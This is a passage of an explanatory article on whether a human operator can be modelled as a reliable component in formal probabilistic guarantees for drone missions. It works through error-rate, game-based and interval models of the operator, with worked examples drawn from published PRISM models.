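# Can a human operator be modelled as a reliable component in formal guarantees for drone missions?

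## A human check on a drone mission, and what a formal guarantee promises

Most drones work out their position from satellite navigation signals. In GPS spoofing, someone transmits counterfeit signals so that a drone miscalculates its position. Harrison (2026), in *Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones*, gives the example of a search team that sends a drone up a mountainside to look for a missing hiker. A false signal shifts the drone's reported position, and the drone adjusts its course and flies into the next valley. Livingstone (2026), in *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO*, gives a military example, reporting Lithuania's account of how Russia steers Ukrainian drones onto allied soil.

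On some missions the safeguard is an operator, a person who supervises one or more drones and makes or confirms some of the mission's decisions. In a geolocation task, the operator compares the drone's camera footage, which shows its actual location, with the map on the control screen, which shows its reported location, and says whether they agree. Elfar, Zhu and colleagues explain in *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols* why asking a human might be worthwhile. Automatic detectors that compare redundant sensors catch crude attacks, but an attacker who controls enough of the sensors and adds only a small error at each step can escape them.

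The operator can also be wrong. An operator who misses an attack lets the drone fly on using a false position, and one who raises a false alarm calls off a flight that was not under attack. Anyone proving something about the mission therefore has to decide how to model the operator's yes-or-no answer mathematically.

### In the loop and on the loop

How much that answer matters depends on the operator's role. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military AI, uses "in the loop" for a system that needs human input at every stage, and "on the loop" for one that a human monitors and can interrupt. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) describes a clear example of an in-the-loop system. A language model drafts the search plan for a drone swarm, and no drone flies until the operator explicitly confirms the plan.

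As fleets grow, the human's role shifts towards supervision. In *Computing on the Fly*, Butler, Stewart and colleagues (2026) imagine a single operator supervising fifty delivery drones and intervening only when a drone meets a situation outside its verified competence. Step-by-step approval would be hard to sustain at that scale. It requires a communications link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* argues that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three.

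In practice the two roles overlap. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (2026) describes supervisors who occasionally take over with direct commands, and who may give wrong ones because they see poorly or have lost track of where things are. The geolocation task also falls between the two roles, since the operator supervises a fleet but a program determines when to prompt them for a check.

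For a mathematical model, much of the difference is in what happens when the operator doesn't respond. If the drone needs approval to proceed, the mission stops. If the drone continues by default, the model needs a "no answer" outcome as well as right and wrong answers, and some attacks will be missed because nobody looked.

### What a formal guarantee is made of

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that a system behaves as required. They start from a model and a property. The model lists the situations the system can be in (its states) and the steps between them. The property is a precise statement of what should happen.

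Properties of missions are usually written in temporal logic, a notation for claims about how events unfold. Three patterns cover most of what a drone mission needs:

- $F\ \textit{target}$: the drone eventually reaches the target.
- $G\ \neg\textit{hazard}$: the drone is never in the hazard zone.
- $\neg\textit{hazard}\ U\ \textit{target}$: the drone reaches the target, and stays out of the hazard zone until it does.

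A drone that never takes off satisfies a guarantee of hazard avoidance without reaching its target. *Security-Aware Synthesis Using Delayed-Action Games* (Elfar, Wang and Pajic, 2019) therefore requires both reachability and hazard avoidance in its study of a supervised drone under attack.

When a model includes random steps, the property sets a bound on a probability. For example, $P_{\geq 0.8}[\neg\textit{hazard}\ U\ \textit{target}]$ means that the probability of arriving safely is at least 0.8. Probabilistic model checking uses an algorithm to check whether the model meets such a bound, or to compute the exact probability. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) surveys the technique as implemented in PRISM, a widely used model checker, and most of the definitions below follow that paper.

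### One small mission in several models

Suppose a drone has one leg left to fly, past a hazard zone to a target. In this invented example, its position report is false with probability 0.1, and if it flies on relying on a false report, it ends up in the hazard zone. Before the last leg, the operator does a geolocation task to check the report. If the report is false, the operator notices with probability 0.8 (the hit rate). If it is true, the operator wrongly reports an attack with probability 0.1 (the false-alarm rate). When the operator reports an attack by answering "mismatch", the drone goes home, which is safe but wastes the flight.

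Because known probabilities determine every step, this is a Markov chain, a set of states in which the probability of moving to each next state depends only on the current one. It has four possible histories.

| Position report | Operator's answer | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | match | target | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| true | mismatch | home | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| false | mismatch | home | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |
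| false | match | hazard | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |

So $P_{\geq 0.8}[\neg\textit{hazard}\ U\ \textit{target}]$ holds, and the probability of never entering the hazard zone is 0.98. Real models have too many histories to list, so they need the algorithm, but it gives the same kind of answer.

If the mission software can choose, before the report comes in, whether to ask for the check or skip it, the model becomes a Markov decision process. In such a process, a controller picks an action in each state, and known probabilities determine what follows. The model consists of a finite set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, a function that gives each permitted pair of state and action a probability distribution over next states, and labels such as *hazard* that mark the states a property refers to. A strategy is a rule that tells the controller what to do in each situation. Once a strategy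 is fixed, the decision process becomes a Markov chain. Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2015), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators*, define a Markov chain as a decision process with a single action available in every state.

Skipping the check gives a 0.9 probability of reaching the target and a 0.1 probability of entering the hazard zone. Asking the operator gives 0.81 and 0.02, as before. In verification, a model checker tests whether a bound holds under every strategy. Here, the hazard probability is at most 0.1 whatever the software does. In synthesis, the model checker looks for a strategy that meets a bound or optimises a property, and the result depends heavily on the property chosen. Maximising the chance of a safe arrival means never consulting the operator, because false alarms prevent more arrivals than the check could ever add, whereas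 minimising the chance of entering the hazard zone means always consulting.

The decision to ask or skip is a nondeterministic choice, meaning that the model assigns it no probabilities. Elfar and colleagues use randomness where nobody can predict the next step but a probability profile is a fair assumption. They use nondeterminism where a player decides, or where the model should cover a whole family of behaviours. The operator's answer could be modelled either way. PRISM's *Human-in-the-Loop UAV Mission Planning* page, which documents a road-surveillance example, changes an operator's route choices from random to nondeterministic because a probability distribution over them may be hard to obtain and enforce.

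When two parties choose separately, the model is a stochastic game. In a turn-based game, each state belongs to one player, who picks the action there, and the next state is again random. A guarantee then means that one side has a strategy for which the probability meets the bound, whatever strategy the other side uses.

If the operator is modelled as an adversary who may give any answer, the check adds nothing to the proof. Reports are still false with probability 0.1, and the operator who is worst for safety says "match" exactly when the report is false. The best available bound on the probability of the hazard is therefore 0.1, the same as without an operator. The operator who is worst for arrival says "mismatch" every time, so the drone never arrives.

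Alternatively, the operator's hit rate can stay at 0.8 while an attacker decides whether to falsify the report. An attacker who wants the drone to end up in the hazard zone will always falsify it, and the operator's check then lowers the probability of that outcome from 1 to 0.2. The order of moves matters here, because software that could see whether the attacker had struck would not need an operator. Elfar and colleagues deal with this in their spoofing game by having the attacker move after the drone. If both the attacker and the operator can make the worst possible choices, the bound is 1 and there is no guarantee.

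The operator can also be modelled as a player trying to make the mission succeed. In one example property from Kwiatkowska and colleagues, a human controller can ensure that the robot arrives without crashing at least 60 percent of the time, however it chooses to carry out the instructions. This means only that a strategy good enough to achieve this exists, and an actual operator may not find it or follow it.

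### The guarantee is conditional

We have now derived hazard bounds of 0.02, 0.1, 0.2 and 1 for the same drone, sky and operator. Each bound is correct for its own model, and they differ because the models represent the operator and the source of the false reports differently. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) write in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* that provable guarantees "relate to the model and not the actual system".

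For a mission with a human check, the theorem in full has the form: *if the operator behaves as modelled, then the mission succeeds with probability at least p*. In symbols, with $\parallel$ for models that run side by side and synchronise on the steps they share,

$$\text{Operator} \parallel \text{Drone} \parallel \text{Environment} \models P_{\geq p}[\neg\textit{hazard}\ U\ \textit{target}].$$

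There are matching conditions for the drone and its surroundings, but Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, consider the operator's part considerably harder to specify. Engineers can model the machine because they design it, and knowledge of the application helps them model the environment, but a model of a person has to cover psychological and social factors that are hard to describe formally. Wang and Pinto add that safety analysis has traditionally included operators only as a remedy for hazards, and rarely as a source of them.

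A claim that somebody has "proved" such a mission safe therefore bundles together three questions, which need different kinds of evidence.

The soundness of the mathematics is the part of a guarantee that formal methods handle well, with a few technical cautions. The usual algorithm, value iteration, approaches the true probability by successive approximation, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues point to variants with a guaranteed error margin. When the controller cannot observe the full state, some central questions are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer them in every case, and tools return upper and lower bounds instead.

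Computation cannot establish whether the operator model is true. Feng and colleagues call their operator model "hypothetical" and say that they built it from broad trends in the human-factors literature. Elfar and colleagues note that theirs leaves out the operator's skill and current workload, and that they assume repeating a task does not change the chance of success. In the small mission, that last assumption would let a second look cut the chance of missing an attack from 0.2 to 0.04. If the operator makes the same mistake both times, the chance stays at 0.2.

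A typing error can change how the modelled operator behaves. In the code for the game version of the road-surveillance example on the PRISM page, one line gives an operator who is tired and under high workload a good result on both random branches. In the earlier version, the second branch leads to a bad result. A model checker run on the code as printed would return a correct answer, but about an operator who cannot fail when tired and under high workload.

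*Is the resulting number useful?* A bound of 1 on the probability of harm is useless because it holds for every mission. Whether a bound of 0.02 is good enough depends on how often people fly the mission and what is in the hazard zone. If each of the fifty drones under one supervisor flies the small mission once, and the flights are independent, the chance that at least one enters the zone could be as high as $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64 percent.

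A computed probability can also be useful when it is inaccurate. If $q$ is the probability of a false report and $h$ is the hit rate, the hazard probability is $q(1-h)$ with the check and $q$ without it. If the true hit rate is 0.6 instead of 0.8, the computed 0.02 is wrong by a factor of two, but the check still lowers the risk, as it does for any $h$ above zero. Parametric model checking returns a formula like $q(1-h)$ instead of a number. Interval models accept a range, so if the hit rate is known only to lie between 0.6 and 0.9, they can still guarantee a hazard probability of at most 0.04. A range makes the condition on the operator easier to meet, though somebody still has to show that the real operator's hit rate stays within it.

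Researchers disagree about what a guarantee should assume about the operator. Some would model the operator as a component with a measured or estimated error rate. Others would leave the operator's choices open, so that the guarantee holds whatever the person does. A third group would base the guarantee on something simpler rather than the operator, such as a verified monitor that overrides any command, human or automatic, that would take the drone past a limit. A combined model gives the operator an error rate, as in the first view, and lets the attacker take any action, as the second view does for the operator.

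## The view that an operator can be modelled by an error rate

Engineers can prove properties of a mission even if its parts sometimes fail, as long as they know how often the parts fail. A motor that cuts out on one flight in a thousand enters a Markov decision process as a transition with probability 0.001, and the model checker uses that number to compute the final bound. Supporters of error rates treat the operator the same way. If an operator misses one attack in five, the model includes a branch with probability 0.2, as in the small mission.

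The evidence behind hardware fault probabilities is often rough too, which helps the case for this view. *A Novel MDP Decomposition Framework for Scalable UAV Mission Planning* (2025) plans flights for a drone whose actuators, the parts that move and steer it, can degrade. Its fault probabilities draw on experiments with faults at 80, 60 and 40 percent effectiveness, but those experiments related the severity of a fault to the drone's performance, not how often faults happen. The paper accepts that probabilities in real deployments come partly from engineering judgement, and that planners may have to recompute the drone's strategy as data accumulate. An estimate of an operator's error rate could also start out rough and improve.

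Modellers already use error rates for components that make judgements. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (2025) checks a robot that helps a person get dressed. A machine-learning classifier monitors the person's state, and the probability of a correct classification is a parameter of a Markov chain. An operator who compares a camera picture with a map does a similar job, and a hit rate and a false-alarm rate can describe either.

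Leaving the operator's mistakes out of the model amounts to setting the error rate to zero. *Developing Operator Models for UAV Search Scheduling* (Bertuccelli, Beckers and Cummings, 2010) shows how this can lead to a worse plan. One operator searches the pictures from several drones for targets of different value. In data from earlier multi-drone experiments, the chance of finding a target fell as a search went on. The paper's figures imply a chance of about 0.47 for a search of 64 time units and 0.11 for one of 118. (The slope of the fitted curve seems to have the wrong sign in print, since as written it would make detection improve with time.) A planner that assumed every search would succeed filled a 250-unit mission with two long, valuable searches and predicted a reward of 14.3. At the fitted rates, those two searches are worth about 3.2, and the best available plan is worth 5.19.

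Probabilities also help engineers decide which problems to fix first. Bolton, Zheng and Kang (2021) observe in *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior* that an analysis that includes human mistakes but not their probabilities can find extremely unlikely failures and offers no way to rank them. This matters for drones, since *Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* (2025) lists human error as a leading cause of accidents, with examples ranging from wrong altitude settings to slow reactions in emergencies.

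### The road-surveillance model

Feng and colleagues developed this view in detail in 2015. In their example, a drone photographs targets on a road network with six waypoints. The drone has 63 possible positions, made up of the six waypoints, eight angles of approach around each waypoint, and nine road points between the waypoints. Some of these positions are inside restricted operating zones, where flying is dangerous or an adversary is more likely to detect the drone.

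The drone does most of its own piloting. The operator steers the camera and decides whether the drone should circle again for a better picture. At three of the waypoints, w2, w5 and w6, the operator also picks the next road. The operator model runs through the same steps at every waypoint:

1. The operator's workload becomes low or high, with probability 0.5 each.
2. The operator gets a good picture with probability $p_l(k)$ under low workload or $p_h(k)$ under high workload. In the baseline case these start at 0.9 and 0.8.
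3. The counter $k$, which records how many pictures the operator has attempted, goes up by one until it reaches a cap.
4. After a bad picture the drone loiters for 10 time units and the operator tries again. After a good one it flies on, and at w2, w5 and w6 the operator chooses a road according to fixed probabilities.

Fatigue enters through a threshold $T$ and a discount factor $f$:

$$p_l(k)=\begin{cases}p_l(0) & \text{if } k<T\\ f\cdot p_l(0) & \text{if } k\geq T\end{cases}$$

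The same rule applies to $p_h$. A more proficient operator has higher starting values, and one who tires easily has a low $T$ or a low $f$. Both good and bad pictures count towards $k$, so a run of failures brings fatigue on sooner.

The operator model is a Markov chain, with nothing left open, and Feng and colleagues chose that deliberately. A Markov decision process has only one decision-maker. If the operator's road choices had been nondeterministic, the synthesis algorithm would have made them on the drone's behalf, and every plan would have assumed an operator who picks whichever road suits the drone. (Their game version avoids this by making the operator a separate player.)

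They then composed the two models, which synchronise whenever the drone loiters or flies. The combined model has around 60,000 states, far below the $10^{10}$ they give as PRISM's limit for decision processes. A strategy for the combined model is a piloting plan for the drone, since the only choices left in the model are the drone's.

### What the model computes

One of their missions starts at w1 and must also cover w2 and w6. Each hop between neighbouring points takes 60 time units. With the baseline accuracies, $T=10$ and $f=0.7$, the fastest plan takes about 400 time units and makes 0.75 visits to restricted zones on average. A plan that never enters a zone takes at least 1,040 time units. A Pareto curve runs between these extremes, made up of the plans that can't improve on one objective without doing worse on the other.

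The code on the PRISM page is simple enough to work through by hand. It leaves the user to set the probability that the operator picks the risky road at w2. Setting this to 0.5 and splitting the remaining probability evenly among the other three roads closely reproduces both results.

The drone flies to w2 first, which takes two hops. With probability 1/2 the operator then sends it down the risky road, which reaches w6 in three hops by way of a restricted zone. With probability 1/6 the operator picks the road back through w1, which takes five hops and is safe. The other two roads are so roundabout that the drone does better to turn back, at a cost of two hops, and let the operator choose again. The risky road therefore comes up before the safe one with probability

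$$\frac{1/2}{1/2+1/6}=0.75,$$

and the expected flying time is 390. A drone that must avoid the zone altogether turns back from every road except the safe one. The operator needs six choices on average to land on it, and the expected flying time rises to 1,020. Retaken pictures account for most of what remains in both cases.

So under the zone-free plan, the drone ignores the operator's choice of road, five times on average, until the operator picks the road the plan requires. The plan also relies on the operator choosing afresh each time with the same probabilities. An operator who picked the risky road for a reason would probably pick it again, or take over from a drone that kept coming back. Fixed probabilities describe slips of attention reasonably well but deliberate decisions poorly.

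The picture-taking accuracies hardly affect this mission, adding about 5 time units to the fastest plan's 390. Feng and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they varied the parameters one group at a time. Changing the road choices moved the Pareto curve most, followed by the accuracies and then the fatigue parameters.

They also computed plans for particular operators, this time minimising fuel, with each hop using one unit. One imaginary operator always stays clear of restricted zones. The best plan visits w6 first, returns the way it came and then goes to w2, using 8 units. Another operator tends to enter the zones, perhaps through lack of training or because they miss the danger under a high workload. The best plan for this operator visits w2 first, lets the operator send the drone through a restricted zone, and uses 5 units.

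The second plan saves fuel by relying on the operator's bad habit. An objective that includes only fuel does not penalise a predictable mistake that endangers the drone, so in this case a more accurate operator model leads to a more dangerous flight. Including the zones in the property, as the Pareto analysis does, fixes this. The plan also depends on the habit lasting, so if better training leads the operator to avoid the zones, the 5-unit route is no longer available.

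### Errors that cost time and errors that nobody sees

Workload is low half the time and high half the time, so a rested operator succeeds with probability $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.8=0.85$. The code draws the workload again for each retake, so this probability stays the same and the expected number of attempts per picture is $1/0.85\approx1.18$. Each extra attempt adds 10 time units of loitering, for an average of about 1.8 units per picture. For a tired operator with $f=0.7$, the success probability falls to 0.595, the expected number of attempts rises to 1.68, and the average extra loitering rises to 6.8 units.

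These amounts are small compared with a 60-unit hop. The retakes for one picture would take as long as one hop only if accuracy dropped to one in seven. With $T=10$, an operator who photographs each of the six waypoints once will usually finish before tiring, because the six pictures take about seven attempts.

Feng and colleagues had no data on real operators and say they used "some fictional numbers", though not arbitrary ones. The discount of 0.7, for instance, fits a study they cite in which response rates on a vigilance task began to decline after as little as three minutes and levelled off at 70 to 80 percent of their initial value. Invented numbers are good enough to demonstrate a method, which was their aim. Measured accuracies wouldn't have changed their results much anyway, because retakes add little to a mission.

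A more serious problem for anyone who wants to reuse the model is that its operator always notices a bad picture. In the code, the operator always responds to a bad picture by waiting and taking another, and never accepts a blurred one and sends the drone on. The accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 therefore describe only how well the operator steers the camera, not how well the operator judges the result.

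Adding the missing branch takes one more parameter. Let $a$ be the probability of a good picture and $m$ the probability that the operator fails to notice a bad one. Each attempt then ends in an accepted good picture with probability $a$, an accepted bad picture with probability $(1-a)m$, or a retake. The chance that the picture finally accepted is bad is

$$\frac{(1-a)\,m}{a+(1-a)\,m}.$$

The table compares the original model with one in which the operator overlooks one bad picture in five.

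| Operator | Bad pictures overlooked | Extra loitering per picture | Accepted picture is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| rested | none | 1.8 | 0% |
| rested | 1 in 5 | 1.4 | 3.4% |
| tired | none | 6.8 | 0% |
| tired | 1 in 5 | 4.8 | 12% |

An operator who overlooks bad pictures finishes sooner, and so looks better when judged by mission time, which is what the original model measures. But even when rested, this operator has a 19 percent chance of ending a six-waypoint mission with at least one useless picture.

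A geolocation task has the same missing branch. An operator can see that a picture is blurred and repeat the attempt, but when an operator looks at a drone's camera footage and wrongly answers "match", nothing on the screen shows the error. The model therefore can't include a transition from "wrong answer" to "ask again". A missed attack looks the same as a correctly cleared flight until the drone turns up in the wrong place, so missed attacks add directly to the probability of harm, as the 0.02 did in the small mission. False alarms are easier to recover from, because the drone can hold its position while someone looks again.

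This also affects how to read a quoted accuracy. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) notes that people sometimes informally put human performance at 95 percent for a given task, and questions whether such figures are realistic when many systems consider only a single point in time and a one-way interaction. For the photographer, a single-shot figure is too pessimistic because it ignores the retake. For the security check, it is close to what the model needs, provided the hit rate and false-alarm rate are given separately. If only one flight in twenty is under attack, an operator who never reports an attack is still 95 percent accurate overall.

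### Later models, and the data behind them

Bolton and colleagues built a probabilistic model that can include errors nobody catches. They describe a task as a hierarchy of activities and actions. At each step, the person may do the right thing or may omit an action, repeat it or do it wrongly. The probabilities come from human reliability analysis, which estimates error rates from the type of task and the working conditions. A translator then turns the description into PRISM code.

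Their test case was a cash machine. If the machine hands over the money before the card, some people leave without the card. The model gave this a probability of 4.5 percent, and earlier studies of this type of slip had found about 5 percent where the design encouraged it. The agreement is encouraging, but it is a single comparison, and the studies didn't measure cash machines in use. They also say that their own predictions seem high, and that absolute accuracy matters less, to some extent, than comparing two designs correctly. That may be enough for choosing a cash machine, but for a mission guarantee of the form $P_{\geq p}$, the number itself must be right, or at least err on the safe side.

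The extra detail also made the model hard to check. Exhaustive probabilistic model checking ran for more than 24 hours before running out of memory on a 128-gigabyte workstation. Bolton and colleagues switched to statistical model checking, which simulates random runs to estimate the probability. With 25,000 runs, which took 37 seconds, they estimated the chance of leaving the card or the cash behind at 7.3 percent, with a 99 percent confidence interval from 6.9 to 7.8. This is a good estimate, but it doesn't prove anything about every run of the model. Their method also assumes that all the randomness comes from the person, so it doesn't yet cover a drone whose position reports may be false. Bolton, Son and colleagues have since turned to skilled habits that become wrong when the task changes.

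*Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the library of individual operator models that Feng and colleagues hoped to build from training logs. Forty participants each supervised six drones for 20 minutes in simulated search-and-rescue missions. The drones' image recognition mistakes objects for people and misses real victims, so the operator has to approve or reject each suspected find. The researchers simulated individual operators using each person's true-positive rate, true-negative rate and average time for each action, so a simulated operator can make mistakes that nobody notices.

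Barr and colleagues then checked whether the simulated runs resembled the person they imitated. They generated six runs for each of ten operators, and a clustering algorithm put 58 of the 60 with the right person. Some of that resemblance is built in, because every simulated run begins with the real operator's settings and copies some of that operator's later changes to them. The check shows that operators differ enough to tell apart, but not that a rate measured in one 20-minute session will predict the rate in the next. The simulated operators were needed to train software that gives advice, which can still be useful despite errors that would invalidate a formal bound.

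Other researchers have replaced the fixed rate with one that depends on the operator's condition. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Supervisory Control for Cyber-Physical Networks* (2018), the success rate depends on the task and on an internal state, which moves away from the region of best performance with each task the operator takes on and recovers with each task they skip. The 2015 model has no recovery, so an operator who passes the threshold stays tired for the rest of the mission.

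A controller can't see such a state and has to infer it from what the operator does. Wang and Pinto describe work that used hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state drives visible behaviour, to predict the next action of someone supervising unmanned vehicles. *When To Seek Help* (2024) fitted a model of this type to data from people supervising a robot that collects objects, with the person's trust in the robot as the hidden state. The robot used the model to decide when to ask for help, and in experiments with people it outperformed a version that ignored trust. This is better evidence than a good fit to old data, because the model had to be useful with people in the loop. But the result only compares two strategies, and gives little evidence about whether any computed probability was correct.

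Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, used responses from 51 participants to fit a model in which the system's good and bad performance can change a supervisor's trust by different amounts. They suggest using separate parameters for clusters of similar people. This is a compromise between a model of the average operator, which may not fit anyone, and a model of each individual, which needs a lot of data from each person.

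Where there are no data from people, a simulated person can be used instead. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, used a driver simulated in ACT-R, a psychological theory of perception and decision-making written as a program. A learning algorithm queried the simulated driver and condensed its behaviour into a machine with 13 states and 52 transitions, small enough for a synthesis tool to use. The algorithm can search for dangerous situations that seldom appear in logs of real behaviour. But the resulting machine is deterministic, so the same history always produces the same action, and it leaves out the random lapses that an error rate describes. Hajnorouzi and colleagues propose testing each synthesised controller against the full simulation and refining the small model wherever it differs from the simulation, but they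 had not yet applied this refinement loop in their case study.

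## The view that the operator's choices should be left open

Every model in the previous section requires probabilities for what the operator will do. Feng and colleagues doubted that these can always be supplied, and their 2015 paper includes a second model that omits some of them. Obtaining a distribution over an operator's road choices requires data on the same person making the same kind of choice. Enforcing a distribution is harder still, because nothing makes a person choose a given road with a probability of 0.5.

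They also point out that an operator may give the drone a new task when something unforeseen happens. A plan that relies on the operator's usual habits could then fail, so they want a plan that works for every choice the operator might make. They assume only that the designer can't or won't restrict what the operator does, not that the operator is hostile. A guarantee for such a plan needs no evidence about which roads people prefer.

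### The operator as a player

In the game version of the road-surveillance model, the drone is player 1 and the operator is player 2. At w2, w5 and w6 the operator can pick any road, and at every waypoint the operator can also pick the angle at which the drone leaves. If $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the two players' strategies, the model checker computes

$$\min_{\sigma_1}\max_{\sigma_2}\; E^{\sigma_1,\sigma_2}[\text{mission time}],$$

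the shortest expected time that the drone can ensure against every possible operator. The quality of the pictures is still random, with the same rules for workload, accuracy and fatigue as before. So the game leaves open what the operator decides, but not how well the operator steers the camera.

An operator with complete freedom can prevent the mission from ever ending. In an example from Feng and colleagues, the operator keeps sending the drone round w2, w6 and w5, so it never covers all six waypoints. That loop would not block the shorter mission in their results, which starts at w1 and only has to cover w2 and w6 as well. But on the road map in PRISM's published code, the operator can block the shorter mission with other choices. If the drone flies to w6 first, the operator can keep sending it back and forth between w6 and w5, so it never reaches w2. If it flies to w2 first, the operator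 can keep it between w2 and w5, so it never reaches w6.

Feng and colleagues fix this with a delegation probability, $p_{del}$, which is the probability that the operator lets the drone choose the road each time it is ready to leave one of the three checkpoints. Otherwise, the operator can choose any road.

The effect is easy to work out by hand for the short mission. The drone reaches w2 in two hops. If it gets to choose, it reaches w6 in three more. If not, the worst operator sends it down a road that leads away from w6, and the drone can do no better than turn back, which costs two hops, and wait for the operator to delegate. It turns back $(1-p_{del})/p_{del}$ times on average, so with 60 time units per hop the expected flying time is

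$$60\left(5+\frac{2(1-p_{del})}{p_{del}}\right)=180+\frac{120}{p_{del}}.$$

| Delegation probability | Worst-case expected flying time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 420 |
| 0.4 | 480 |
| 0.1 | 1,380 |
| 0.01 | 12,180 |
| 0 | no finite bound |

A delegation probability is a weaker assumption than a distribution over roads. It is a single number that isn't tied to a particular map, and Feng and colleagues suggest measuring it from how often an operator delegates in training. But it still describes a person's choice by a probability, and the calculation draws that choice again on every visit, which suits deliberate decisions as poorly as fixed road probabilities do.

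### The price of that freedom

Feng and colleagues report an expected time of around 3,500 units when the operator delegates nothing, compared with about 400 with fixed road probabilities. Both figures are for the short mission, in which each loiter takes 10 units and each hop takes 60. The 400 figure uses the earlier model's baseline settings and averages over the operator's choices, while the 3,500 figure assumes the worst choices throughout. They don't give the accuracy and fatigue settings used for the 3,500 figure, but those affect only the loitering.

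The 3,500 figure is hard to interpret. On the published map, an operator who never delegates can block the mission forever, so the worst-case expected time should be infinite. The paper does not explain why its figure is finite. Its trade-off plot also includes a curve for zero delegation, although the time axis ends at 1,200. By the formula above, 3,500 units would correspond to an operator who delegates a little under 4 percent of the time. The figure is best read as a sign of how steeply the time rises as delegation approaches zero, not as a bound.

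### A slip in the part that stays fixed

The game's code contains the typing error mentioned earlier, which gives a tired operator under high workload a good picture every time. With the baseline accuracies and a fatigue discount of 0.7, a tired operator should get a good picture 59.5 percent of the time, with an average of 6.8 units of extra loitering per picture. In the code as printed, the operator gets a good picture 81.5 percent of the time, and the average extra loitering is 2.3 units. Setting the discount to 1 exposes the error, because fatigue should then make no difference, but the operator's success rate rises from 85 to 95 percent when they become tired.

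The slip may well have affected a published result. One of the paper's plots shows mission time for an operator who tires at the start, with delegation probabilities from 0.4 to 1 and fatigue discounts from 0.2 to 1. Its time axis stops at 500. For the slowest combination, a hand calculation with the baseline accuracies gives almost exactly 500 units from the code as printed and more than 600 once the line is corrected. This suggests that Feng and colleagues drew the plot using code that already contained the faulty line, although the axis might cut off the higher curves.

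This mistake matters little in a demonstration with invented numbers, but in a real safety case it would make a correctly computed bound too optimistic. The model checker considered every road the operator could choose, but that gave no protection because the mistake was in the part of the operator model that the game keeps fixed.

### Allowing some distributions and not others

Many assumptions are possible between a fixed distribution and complete freedom. Feng and colleagues describe this range using an "admissible operating region", the set of distributions over the operator's options that a guarantee has to cover.

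A distribution over three roads X, Y and Z is three non-negative numbers that add up to 1, so every distribution is a point in a triangle. Each corner represents always picking one particular road. An operator with complete freedom can be anywhere in the triangle, and the fixed probabilities of the earlier model are a single point. A smaller triangle inside the large one allows the operator limited variation. To build this into the game, the modeller lets the operator player choose one of the smaller triangle's three corners, and chance then picks the road with that corner's probabilities. By choosing among the corners at random, the operator can produce any distribution inside the smaller triangle.

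Suppose we can infer from training logs that an operator at w2 sends the drone along the direct road to w6 at least 20 percent of the time, but can infer nothing about how the operator chooses among the other roads. The worst-case flying time is then 780 units, the same as for a delegation probability of 0.2. The region could also cover several operators with different habits, as long as it contains all of their distributions.

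Feng and colleagues propose refining the region step by step. The designer finds the corner that harms the mission most, collects data on whether operators ever behave that way, shrinks the region if they don't, and runs the analysis again. This focuses data collection on the operator choices that matter most. But because the process ends when mission performance is satisfactory, a designer under pressure could keep shrinking the region until the analysis gives the desired result. The evidence for each cut therefore has to justify it independently of that result.

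### Intervals in place of exact probabilities

The operator's accuracy can be left open in the same way. The interval models mentioned earlier are a type of robust Markov decision process, in which the guarantee must hold for the worst transition probabilities in a given set. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe this as a game against an imaginary opponent called nature, who picks the probabilities from that set. Both PRISM and Storm, another model checker, can solve such models.

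Suppose an operator has to make three independent checks, and each answer is right with a probability somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9. The probability that all three are right is then between

$$0.6^3=0.216 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.9^3=0.729.$$

A guarantee of success can use only the lower figure. Using the midpoint, 0.75, would give 0.42, nearly twice as much. This ratio grows with the number of checks, and after ten checks the guaranteed probability is 0.006. The lower bound does not require the checks to be fully independent, as long as the chance of a right answer is at least 0.6 at each check, whatever happened at the earlier ones. The operator can therefore improve or tire within the range.

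The bound also depends on whether the operator's hit rate can vary within a mission. Suppose the drone comes to harm only if the operator catches an attack on the first leg and misses one on the second. If the hit rate $h$ is unknown but the same on both legs, the probability of harm is $h(1-h)$, which is at most 0.24 for $h$ between 0.6 and 0.9. If the rate can differ between legs, the worst case is 0.9 on the first and 0.6 on the second, and the bound rises to 0.36. Suilen and colleagues call a set of probabilities rectangular when the choice in one place doesn't restrict the choice in another. Rectangular sets are generally easier to compute with, but they can include operators who don't exist, such as one whose hit rate is high only when catching an attack leads to harm.

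The width of an interval should come from data. If an operator gets 32 of 40 test cases right, the standard exact method gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.64 to 0.91, close to the range in the example. With 320 of 400 right, the interval narrows to about 0.76 to 0.84, and the guarantee for three checks rises to roughly 0.43. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) takes the same general approach, learning a model from samples and then looking for a strategy that is robust to the remaining uncertainty. The guarantee also depends on the confidence level, because the true rate may lie outside the interval.

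In an early application to people, *Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior* (2014), Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues recorded people in a driving simulator, sometimes while a phone prompted them to answer calls or texts. From over an hour of data, they built a Markov model of each driver on a stretch of road with two bends and computed the probability that the driver would leave the road.

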